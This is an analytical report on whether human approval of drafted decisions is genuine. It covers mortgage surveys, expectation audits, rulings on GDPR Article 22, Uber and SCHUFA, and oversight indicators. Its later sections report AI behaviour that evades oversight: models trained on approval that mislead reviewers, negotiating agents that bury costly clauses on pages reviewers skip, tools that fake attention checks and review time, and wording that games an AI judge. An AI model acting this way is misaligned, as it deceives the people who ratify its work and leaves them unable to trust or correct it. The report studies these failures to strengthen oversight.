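A regular survey of American mortgage borrowers shows what asking about surprise after approval can reveal. Borrowers sign the final papers at a "closing", weeks after choosing a loan, and the terms may have changed by then. *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Public Use File Select Weighted Tabulations* (Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) gives borrowers' answers for loans made between 2013 and 2023.

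| What borrowers reported about loans made in 2023 | Home purchases | Refinancing and other loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms such as the interest rate differed at closing from what they expected | 7% | 7% |
| They needed more cash than expected | 11% | 5% |
| They needed less cash than expected | 15% | 7% |
| Costs were not similar to those the lender had disclosed | 13% | 14% |
| They didn't know if the loan had a penalty for early repayment | 28% | 18% |

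More home buyers were pleasantly surprised about cash at closing than unpleasantly surprised, so a survey that counted all surprises together would make closings look worse than they were. Auditors should report good and bad surprises separately.

The last row covers borrowers who don't know whether their loan has a repayment penalty. They can't be surprised by the penalty terms at closing, but some of them may be when they try to repay early. Even so, 69% of the same home buyers were very satisfied with the closing process, and only 5% were not satisfied at all.

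A change for the worse does not always surprise people. In 2023, 29% of people refinancing said their interest rate had risen after their final application, but only 7% said their terms at closing were not what they expected. Presumably most of those whose rate rose had learned of the increase before signing. Early notice makes approval more meaningful because it gives people a chance to look elsewhere, but it also lowers the surprise rate without making the loan any cheaper.

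*National Survey of Mortgage Originations Technical Documentation* (Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey samples about 6,000 newly made mortgages each quarter. It therefore leaves out people who were so surprised at closing that they walked away, and whose refusal would have been the best evidence of genuine ratification. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA, 2026), which helps run the survey, reports that on average borrowers returned about 27% of the questionnaires and about 23% were usable. The statisticians weight the answers to allow for non-response, but weighting can't fully correct for it if surprised borrowers are especially keen or reluctant to reply.

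The rate of surprise is very different when surprise is defined differently. Inman's *Borrower surveys pinpoint closings as problem area for lenders* (2022) reports an industry survey in which 38% of borrowers had surprises at closing, including missing or inaccurate documents as well as unexpected rates and fees. Missing documents reduced borrowers' willingness to recommend the lender slightly more than an unexpected interest rate did. Yet a higher rate may cost a borrower thousands of dollars, while a missing form may take only an afternoon to sort out, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of loss.

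### An expectation audit

A company can apply the same idea to its own agreements through an expectation audit. Soon after an approval, an auditor asks the purchasing manager who signed the agreement, and the people it will affect, such as the plant manager and the finance director, what they think it contains. The auditor records their answers and compares them with the text. If, for example, the purchasing manager knew about an indexation clause and the others did not, she understood the draft but accepted a risk on their behalf without telling them. If none of them knew, the review missed the clause.

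Here are the plant manager's answers about the carton contract, which covers two million cartons over a year.

| Question | What he believed | What the contract contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price at the start | 50 cents | 50 cents | Match |
| What can change the price | Nothing for a year | The supplier's own index, each quarter | Worse |
| When payment is due | After 30 days | After 60 days | Better |
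| Who pays if delivery is late | The supplier | The supplier | Match |
| Notice needed to leave | Don't know | Six months | Unknown |

Two of the five terms differ from what he believed, so the surprise rate is 40%. Only one of those two is worse than he believed, so the rate of bad surprises is 20%. The "don't know" should be counted separately. In the Facebook survey, Ayres and Schwartz offered some randomly chosen participants the answer "I have no idea". They estimated that 41% of the people who chose it would have been right if they had been made to guess, compared with 51% of those who gave an answer. So counting every "don't know" as a mistake would overstate surprise, and leaving them all out would make a principal who knows very little look better informed than he is.

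Ayres and Schwartz recommend measuring the cost of mistakes as well as their frequency and direction. Suppose the supplier's index rises 8% after the first quarter and stays there. The company pays 50 cents for the first 500,000 cartons and 54 cents for the other 1.5 million, or $1,060,000 in total. It expected to pay $1,000,000, and could have bought the cartons elsewhere at a fixed 52 cents for $1,040,000. Because of the clause, the company pays $20,000 more than it would have elsewhere, so it should have refused the deal. The longer payment period is worth only about $5,000 if the company borrows at 6%, so it would be a serious error to treat the two surprises as equal and opposite.

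The auditor also needs to know whether the surprise would have changed the decision. If the auditor reveals the clause and then asks "Would you have signed if you had known?", the plant manager may be tempted to give the answer that makes him look careful. The auditor would do better to describe several possible price clauses, including the real one, before the manager sees the text, and ask which he would have sent back. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025) surveyed how misleading people find three familiar kinds of consumer contract. An audit could add a similar question, because people can be wrong about a term without feeling misled.

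An expectation audit still works when people approve only a mandate, so that there are no refusals or review times to record for individual contracts. An auditor can ask the executives who set the limits to describe the worst deal those limits permit, then compare their answers with the worst deal the agent made. In Project Deal, a researcher could have asked participants beforehand for the lowest price at which their agents would sell each item.

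A low surprise rate is evidence that people understood a contract, but not that they could or would have refused a worse one.

### Making surprises disappear

The easiest way to lower a surprise rate is to lower expectations. A supplier could attach a notice to every draft that prices, quantities and delivery dates may change. A manager who sees it often enough will stop being surprised by changes, though the contracts are no better than before. Ayres and Schwartz expect something similar to happen to their warning boxes. Once most people have learned to expect a term, the seller may return it to the small print. They see this as the scheme working, since the term no longer misleads people. But a manager who expects bad terms may also stop asking for better ones.

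An auditor can detect the effect of blanket warnings by asking the manager to predict a price range. If she used to predict an April price of 49 to 51 cents and now predicts 40 to 70, the warnings have made her predictions vaguer without making her better informed. The auditor should therefore record the width of her range as well as whether the true price falls inside it.

A supplier can keep the number of publicly known disputes low by requiring private arbitration or by settling each dispute on condition that the customer keeps it confidential. An expectation audit avoids this problem because it relies on what the company's own staff believed, not on what became public. A buyer comparing several suppliers, however, would have to ask the suppliers' other customers, some of whom may have promised not to answer.

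Faulty memory can distort the rate even when respondents are honest. After the carton price rises, the plant manager may wrongly remember that everyone thought it was fixed, or that he had doubts from the start. The remedy is to record his beliefs when he approves the agreement and lock the record until the audit.

Some principals will also pretend to be surprised to get out of a deal that has gone badly. Suppose a company has 20 contracts with an indexation clause, and prices rise under ten of them and fall under the other ten. If managers say the clause surprised them in eight of the contracts where prices rose but only one where they fell, ignorance of the clause is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they agreed to all 20 before knowing which way prices would go. Part of the difference may be innocent, since people check a bill more closely when it has gone up. Recording managers'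 beliefs when they approve a contract would help to distinguish pretence from real surprise, provided they can't use those records to reopen the deal. If they can, they have a reason to record false beliefs, such as that they can leave whenever they like.

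## What courts and regulators accept as real review

Judges and regulators sometimes have to rule on whether a person really made a decision that a machine or a colleague had prepared. They rely on the evidence each side presents, which rarely includes planted errors or a survey of surprises. Their rulings show what counts as genuine review when someone has a strong reason to dispute it, but not whether the accepted reviews catch any errors.

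### Article 22 and the token gesture

Many of the European cases concern Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions. A company may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

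Article 22 doesn't cover the carton contract because it isn't a decision about a person. It could well cover an AI agent's decision to end a self-employed driver's contract. A reviewer under Article 22 is also there to protect the person affected, whereas the purchasing manager reviews drafts to protect her employer.

Under guidelines the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that human involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that, under the official guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

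An auditor can check authority and competence without examining any decisions, but "routinely" refers to a pattern across many decisions and has no numerical threshold.

### The SCHUFA score

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a pattern in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a consumer a score of 85.96%, and a lender had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase any errors. SCHUFA told her the score but described its method only in general terms, citing business confidentiality. SCHUFA does not lend money itself, so the court had to decide whether producing a score could be a decision.

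The EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the ruling relied on the referring German court's description of the facts, which said that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

That phrase is a rough measure of how often people depart from a machine's output. Like a company's rejection rate, it can't by itself separate careful reviewers from careless ones. The court didn't need to tell them apart, because it was trying to close a gap in the law. If the score was not a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender couldn't, because it had not calculated it. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the lender's staff were careless. Verfassungsblog also points out that the same score may be a decision when one bank uses it and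 not when another does, and the agency can't know in advance how each bank will use it.

In a later ruling, in February 2025, the same court dealt with what people can find out. Rijo reports that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or a court.

### Two employees at Uber

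Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process at Uber. Uber's software had flagged four drivers for fraud, and the company had permanently closed their accounts. Uber said specialist staff investigated each flag and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the first court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human involvement.

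In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim of meaningful human review for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases where a conversation with a suspended driver had decided whether he lost his account. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

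The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview is evidence that somebody heard his side, but it is weaker evidence that anything he said could have saved his account, since a company could interview every driver and still close every account. The figures Uber did not provide would have been more useful, because they would have shown whether these interviews ever changed the result.

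A rule that two employees must both uphold a flag against a driver also protects drivers less than it seems if the second employee copies the first. Suppose each employee, working alone, would clear a wrongly flagged driver 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one clears him is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the second sees the first's answer and always agrees, the chance stays at 30%. To judge how much the rule protects drivers, a court would need to know how often the two employees disagreed.

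The appeal court also held that people have a right to an explanation of the algorithm only if the decision was fully automated. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The ruling also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer and overstate what the reviewer does, because they may then not have to explain the algorithm.

The largest penalty so far concerned decisions with no human reviewer. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivating them over low customer ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention". According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations.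 EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The case offers little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be, but the size of the fine gives companies a strong incentive to have one.

### The British checklist

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that UK law, which used to ban such decisions with exceptions, has generally allowed them with safeguards since 5 February 2026.

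The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, spelled out "meaningful" in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria, under which the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
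- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Under the guidance, the reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A company that reviews a random 20 of 200 decisions therefore doesn't satisfy the guidance, although it may learn more about its system from that sample than from 200 hurried signatures.

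The guidance is also relevant to companies that approve a mandate instead of each deal. The ICO does not count designing a system as involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person. But if a person sets a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO treats the decision as that person's, even though software applies it. A mandate to hire any courier who charges less than £6 a delivery resembles the card rule, unlike a mandate to offer each courier the lowest rate the agent predicts he will accept.

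One of the ICO's examples requires less than its criteria do. An HR manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the clocking-in system, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The example doesn't specify whether she has ever declined to issue a warning. The first Dutch court accepted Uber's reviews based on a similar description.

The criteria may still change. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment from May (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

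### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions.

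The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date its rules for most high-risk uses would start to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include buying cartons, but it does include using AI to make decisions about workers' terms of employment. Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to reverse an output, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs the overseer has to catch.

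### Officials who almost never disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Staff were allowed to change a person's category, but the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported that staff questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions. If the algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong category, staff corrected fewer than a tenth of its mistakes.

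Working conditions suggest why staff rarely overrode the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes heavy workloads, too little training and unclear rules on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These details make the low override rate much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping, because they rule out the explanation that staff were free to disagree and rarely saw a reason to.

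Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year. The tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data officials could use. Critics objected to the lack of overrides, but this did not decide the case.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect justified trust, but questions how independent the officers' judgement was. Settling this would require comparing the officers' changes to the ratings with what later happened to the victims, allowing for the protection that each rating triggered.

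Reviewers may also disagree with a system for the wrong reasons. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals received hiring or lending advice from AI systems, one designed to reduce discrimination and another not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. If override rates were used to measure independent judgement, every rejection of the fairer recommendation would count as evidence of it.

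### Two hours on a merger

The best-known American ruling on a hasty approval concerns the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. In 1980, Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the company, negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, about 48% above the market price. He called the directors to a Saturday meeting without telling them the subject and presented the deal in 20 minutes. They approved it after about two hours. None of them had read the merger agreement, and Van Gorkom signed it that evening without reading it, at a party for the opening of Chicago's opera season.

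American courts usually leave directors' decisions alone if the directors informed themselves first. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that Trans Union's directors had not done so and were grossly negligent. They had no valuation of the company. They also didn't know how Van Gorkom had chosen the price of $55 a share, which was based on what a buyer could finance, not on what the company was worth. No emergency forced them to decide that day. Their two-hour meeting might have been long enough if they had received the papers a week earlier.

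Trans Union's shareholders then approved the merger by a large majority. The court held that this vote did not excuse the directors' own uninformed approval, because the shareholders had not received all the important facts.

The court sent the case back for a judge to determine what the shares had been worth, without ruling that $55 was too low, and the parties settled for about $23.5 million. The directors' breach was their failure to inform themselves, so a board that had studied the deal for a month could have approved the same price safely. This standard protects honest directors from being judged in hindsight, but it also makes evidence of study valuable even if the study changes nothing.

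Daniel Fischel, a law professor, predicted that companies would no longer attempt a major transaction without buying supporting documents from outside consultants. Boards did come to rely on fairness opinions, letters in which an investment bank states that a price is fair. The bank often earns most of its fee only if the deal goes through. In 1986, Delaware let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness. This reduced directors' personal risk, but boards still had good reasons to keep a thorough record.

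These records have some value. A proper valuation would have given Trans Union's directors something to compare with $55, and a bank has to do some calculations before it signs a letter. But a board can collect the same documents for a deal it would never have refused. The ICO's record-keeping requirement has the same weakness, since a manager can paste "I reviewed all relevant factors" under every decision.

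A matching test can at least expose notes like that. An auditor removes names and prices from 20 of a manager's review notes and asks a colleague to match them to the 20 drafts. If the notes are interchangeable, the colleague will match about one correctly by chance. If he matches 15 correctly, the notes contain details specific to the drafts, but the manager may still have been willing to approve all 20.

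### Why nobody asks for a catch rate

These bodies ask about authority and information far more often than about results.

| Ruling or guidance | Authority to change the decision | Information | Time | How often reviewers disagree | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | Only "routinely" | No |
| SCHUFA | No | No | No | "In almost all cases" | No |
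| Uber appeal | No | Contact with the driver | No | Noted the lack of examples | No |
| ICO draft | Yes | Yes | Review must come first | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Van Gorkom* | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EDPS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

The EDPS goes furthest, recommending that outside auditors examine how far reviewers depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether they should record their own judgement before seeing the system's. It also suggests testing reviewers with simulated anomalies, as airports test screeners with fictional bombs, and calls for standard measures of whether reviewers detect and correct errors. But its report offers no legal interpretation, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring these suggestions.

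Courts have a fair reason for not asking about catch rates, because Article 22 is about whether a person made the decision, not how well they made it. A tired loan officer who misreads a file has still exercised judgement. A driver's lawyer could also argue that an average is weak evidence about one case, because reviewers who catch 70% of false fraud flags may never have opened her client's file.

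Neither point helps with a reviewer who would confirm any flag. She isn't making a decision in any useful sense, and a description of her powers and training won't reveal that. Companies also have a reason to write procedures without testing their reviewers. If a test shows that reviewers catch 14% of errors, the company's opponents may use the result in court. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring every company to run such tests.

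Uber could fairly easily have given the appeal court better proof by mixing 40 fictional files into the queue that its two-person teams reviewed. Half would have described innocent drivers whom the software had wrongly flagged, and half would have described clear fraud. If the teams had cleared 15 of the 20 innocent drivers and only one of the 20 fraudsters, the judges would have had direct evidence that the review could change the result.

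## How AI on either side can game the measures

A catch rate from last year may no longer hold if the AI that writes the drafts has since adapted to the reviewer. The reviewer may also have her own AI, which can answer an auditor's questions or write her objections. Either AI can make a review look better than it is, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

### Drafts that adapt to the reviewer

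A vendor might train a negotiating agent on records of which drafts managers approved, or test several versions and keep the one with the highest approval rate. Some of this adaptation helps the company, such as when the agent stops bringing back prices the purchasing manager always refuses.

Suppose an AI agent negotiates a contract for two million cartons, and the manager who reviews it checks only the price. The supplier will take a cent off each carton if the contract keeps the indexation clause on page 22. The discount is worth $20,000, but the clause will probably cost the company $40,000. The manager is more likely to approve the contract with the discount, although it is worse for the company. Training on her approvals will therefore favour agents that make this trade, and over many contracts bad terms will accumulate in the parts that reviewers don't check.

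The same pressure affects the summary. A summary that opens with the discount and mentions a "standard price review" near the end will win more approvals than one that opens with the price review clause, though both may be entirely true. If managers approve more readily after winning a concession, training will also favour agents that ask for slightly too much and then let the manager strike out the excess. Human negotiators already do this, but the experiments described below did not test whether AI agents learn to.

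This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. A high approval rate is normally a sign of good drafts, but it becomes a less reliable sign once someone uses it to select agents.

Selection alone can make an agent's approval rate overstate the quality of its drafts. Suppose a vendor tests 100 versions of an agent and picks the one with the highest approval rate, which depends partly on the quality of the drafts and partly on the persuasiveness of the summaries. If the two are unrelated and contribute equally to the differences in approval, about half of the winning version's lead will come from persuasiveness. The company still gets better drafts, but the improvement is only about half of what the approval rate suggests.

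Optimising harder for a measure can make the results worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on language models trained to score well on an automated imitation of human preferences. Past a certain point, raising that score lowered the models' performance by a more reliable standard.

### Wrong answers that win approval

The clearest early evidence with human reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, using automated scores in place of human approval. They then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer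 or ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and training score | Change in approval rate | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, score built for the task | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, score based on general preferences | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained models argued more coherently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

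A company that tracked reviewers' effort would have missed the problem. After the models were trained, reviewers spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and ran slightly more tests, but the share of wrong programs they caught fell by 18 percentage points. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the outputs improved and wrong ones misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from what the training rewarded. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current negotiating agent would do.

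Later work found that training can also favour true but misleading statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. When one assistant had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the opposite in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. Its internal estimates of the truth remained nearly as accurate, but its claims depended on them less. Misleading true statements became more common, and the customer loss associated with each one nearly doubled.

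Statements that are accurate but misleading are a particular problem for ratification because an auditor who checks each sentence of a summary against the contract will find no error. Liang and colleagues found more misleading language when they told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model classified the statements and people disagreed widely about which ones were misleading. A negotiating agent whose vendor earns a fee on every closed deal is in a similar position to those assistants.

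Training can also make a model more persuasive with only a small increase in falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. For one model, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one extra pitch in 300. Real people preferred the trained version's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

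What a company asks its agent to explain may also matter. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) asked participants to judge AI answers to science and maths problems too hard for them to solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Responsiveness |
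| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 47% | 39% | 8 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 42% | 25% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 21 points |

In these figures, people who saw only supporting arguments told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than those who saw none, so Palod and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. But the people who saw only supporting arguments also accepted more wrong answers, which is the worse mistake when a bad contract does far more harm than a needless query. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Asking the agent for the best case against signing is still an easy precaution.

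### Evidence of review that nobody did

The manager can use AI too. Online surveys provide the best evidence of what AI can fake, because researchers have long used reading times, attention checks and comprehension questions to check whether respondents are paying attention. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent and gave it 20 kinds of attention check, 300 times each. It passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. It also answered questions about a text correctly, took a plausible time to read each page, and wrote opinions in a style that fit the education level of the person it was imitating.

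Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger by treating different risks as one. One member of the Rothschild team works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found chatbots had not yet infiltrated the data. Prolific employees also co-wrote that study.

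That dispute matters less for ratification, where the main concern is what a manager could do if her bonus depended on the measures. While she was away, a tool like Westwood's could keep a contract open for a suitable time, answer the auditor's questions and draft an objection to clause 14.

Perhaps more often, a manager would do part of the work herself. In a pilot study, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of online participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, which suggests that many were getting help from AI. If the manager instead reads an AI's answer on her phone and types it in her own words, the log will look like that of a person doing the work herself.

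### Can an AI reviewer make ratification genuine?

A ratifier can use AI without cheating. Suppose the manager's AI reviewer reads each draft in full, applies the company's limits and warns her about the indexation clause. She reads the warning and refuses the contract.

There is a strong case that her decision to refuse the deal was genuine. It depended on the draft, since a contract without the clause would have brought no warning. She understood the important term once the reviewer pointed it out, perhaps better than if she had looked for it alone on page 22. Directors rely on lawyers in the same way. And if AI agents produce more drafts than anyone can read, requiring unaided review would make genuine ratification impossible.

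The objection is that her decision depends on the reviewer's report, and on the draft only if the report is right. If the reviewer had missed the clause, she would have signed. Relying on an adviser is reasonable if she has some way of learning when the adviser is bad, but people seem to find that hard to learn without help.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI adviser and then reconsidered their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong adviser 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right adviser 38%.

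The questions were deliberately difficult. In a trial run, people choosing between two options were right only 47% of the time, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. A manager who knows the carton trade should do better on price and delivery, but probably not on unfamiliar legal terms. She will also rarely get prompt feedback, because an indexation clause may do no harm until the index rises.

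So an AI reviewer can make the company's ratification genuine without the manager contributing much to it. If she sets the reviewer's limits, questions its reports and notices when it fails, she is a real part of the decision. If she forwards its verdicts, the reviewer is deciding and she is a rubber stamp. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to measure:

- the AI reviewer's own catch rate and false-alarm rate, for the terms this company cares about;
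- how often the manager overrules the reviewer when an auditor has planted a false all-clear or a needless warning in its report;
- whether the reviewer misses the same faults as the negotiating agent; and
- whether anyone who profits from the deal supplied or configured the reviewer.

An AI reviewer that shares the negotiating agent's blind spots could get a misleadingly good test score. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the faults that auditors invent, but only 40% of those the agent leaves in its drafts, because the reviewer and the agent run on the same model. If the agent produces 20 bad drafts, 12 will get past the reviewer, while we would expect only two from its test score.

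AI can also game an AI reviewer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that imitated wording an AI judge favoured, raising its score from 23.1% to 80.0% with no real gain in precision. Refining a judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The paper argues for fixed rules, which in purchasing might mean software that blocks any contract whose price follows the supplier's own index. Persuasive wording has no effect on such a rule, but a clause with the same effect and different terms might get past it.

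### Paying for the measurable part of the job

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding the measures can reduce the review they are supposed to reflect. Their model concerns a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In a simple version, an hour of work takes the same effort whichever task she spends it on. If her employer pays a bonus for test scores and nothing for finding hidden faults, she earns more for every hour she moves from searching to studying for the test, so she stops searching. If it pays a flat salary instead, she has no reason to prefer either task and will divide her time as her employer asks, so it may be best to pay no bonus at all.

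If AI can produce the test answers and the reading time, the manager spends almost no time on those tasks and in principle has more time to find faults. But she still earns nothing for finding them, and the company loses the information the measures used to provide.

Suppose a company receives 200 drafts in a year, 20 of them bad, and gives its manager targets for refusals, review time and test scores. She has an AI tool choose ten drafts at random and write a plausible objection to each. The tool also keeps every draft open for a time that suits its length and answers the comprehension questions. On average, one of the ten refused drafts will be bad.

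| Measure | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts refused | At least 4% | 5% (10 of 200) |
| Median review time | At least 15 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Average test score | At least 80% | 92% |
| Catch rate | None | 5% (1 of 20) |
| False-alarm rate | None | 5% (9 of 180) |

She meets every target, but her responsiveness is 5 minus 5, or zero. The company has signed 19 bad contracts and turned down nine good ones. A manager who approved everything might have been better for the company, because it would have signed only one more bad contract and kept all nine good ones.

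### Two lists of indicators

Two recent papers propose combining measures instead of relying on one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists signs that someone overseeing any kind of AI agent has stopped paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that approvals at a financial firm are "substantive".

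| Indicator | General list | Financial-services list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | Does it fall while approvals stay constant, or fail to rise with complexity? | How long do approvals take? |
| Refusals | Does disagreement decline over time or with complexity? | How often do reviewers refuse? |
| Edits | Not listed | How often do reviewers make changes? |
| Questions | Do reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise? | Not listed |
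| Planted errors | Do reviewers catch them? | Do reviewers catch them? |
| Agent's style | Does it become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire? | Not listed |
| Past decisions | Do they hold up when someone re-examines them? | Not listed |

The general list is harder to game because it mostly concerns how measures change together. Its question about the agent's style is the only one in either list that addresses drafts that adapt to a tired reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which tired people approve confident summaries and training on those approvals produces more such summaries. They present this as a possibility, not a finding, and acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to their own indicators.

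The financial-services list has clearer consequences. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a firm can't claim that people approve an agent's actions just because the software requires a click. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the firm must classify the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help when needed. This is a sensible way to treat a rubber stamp, but it gives a firm that wants the stricter human-approval label a reason to produce edits and refusals. An honest reviewer might have no edits or refusals to show if the agent brings back only good drafts.

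The manager in the worked example would do well on most of the measures in both lists. Her tool could make review time rise with complexity and send the agent more questions about large contracts. Planted errors or a re-examination of her past decisions would expose her. Neither list includes a comprehension score or a surprise rate, so neither would reveal a plant manager who had misunderstood what the company signed.

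### Which defences hold up

Checking how measures relate to each other catches a crude tool but not one that reads the contract, because such a tool can find the unusual clause on page 22 and keep that page open longer. The check is much stronger if it compares the manager's behaviour with something that neither she nor her software controls.

Outside experts can detect random refusals by re-reading the drafts without knowing which ones the reviewer refused. In the worked example, they would find that about 10% of drafts were bad both among those she refused (1 of 10) and among those she approved (19 of 190), which is what random refusals produce. To pass this test, her tool would have to find bad drafts and refuse mostly those, which would give the company the protection it wanted.

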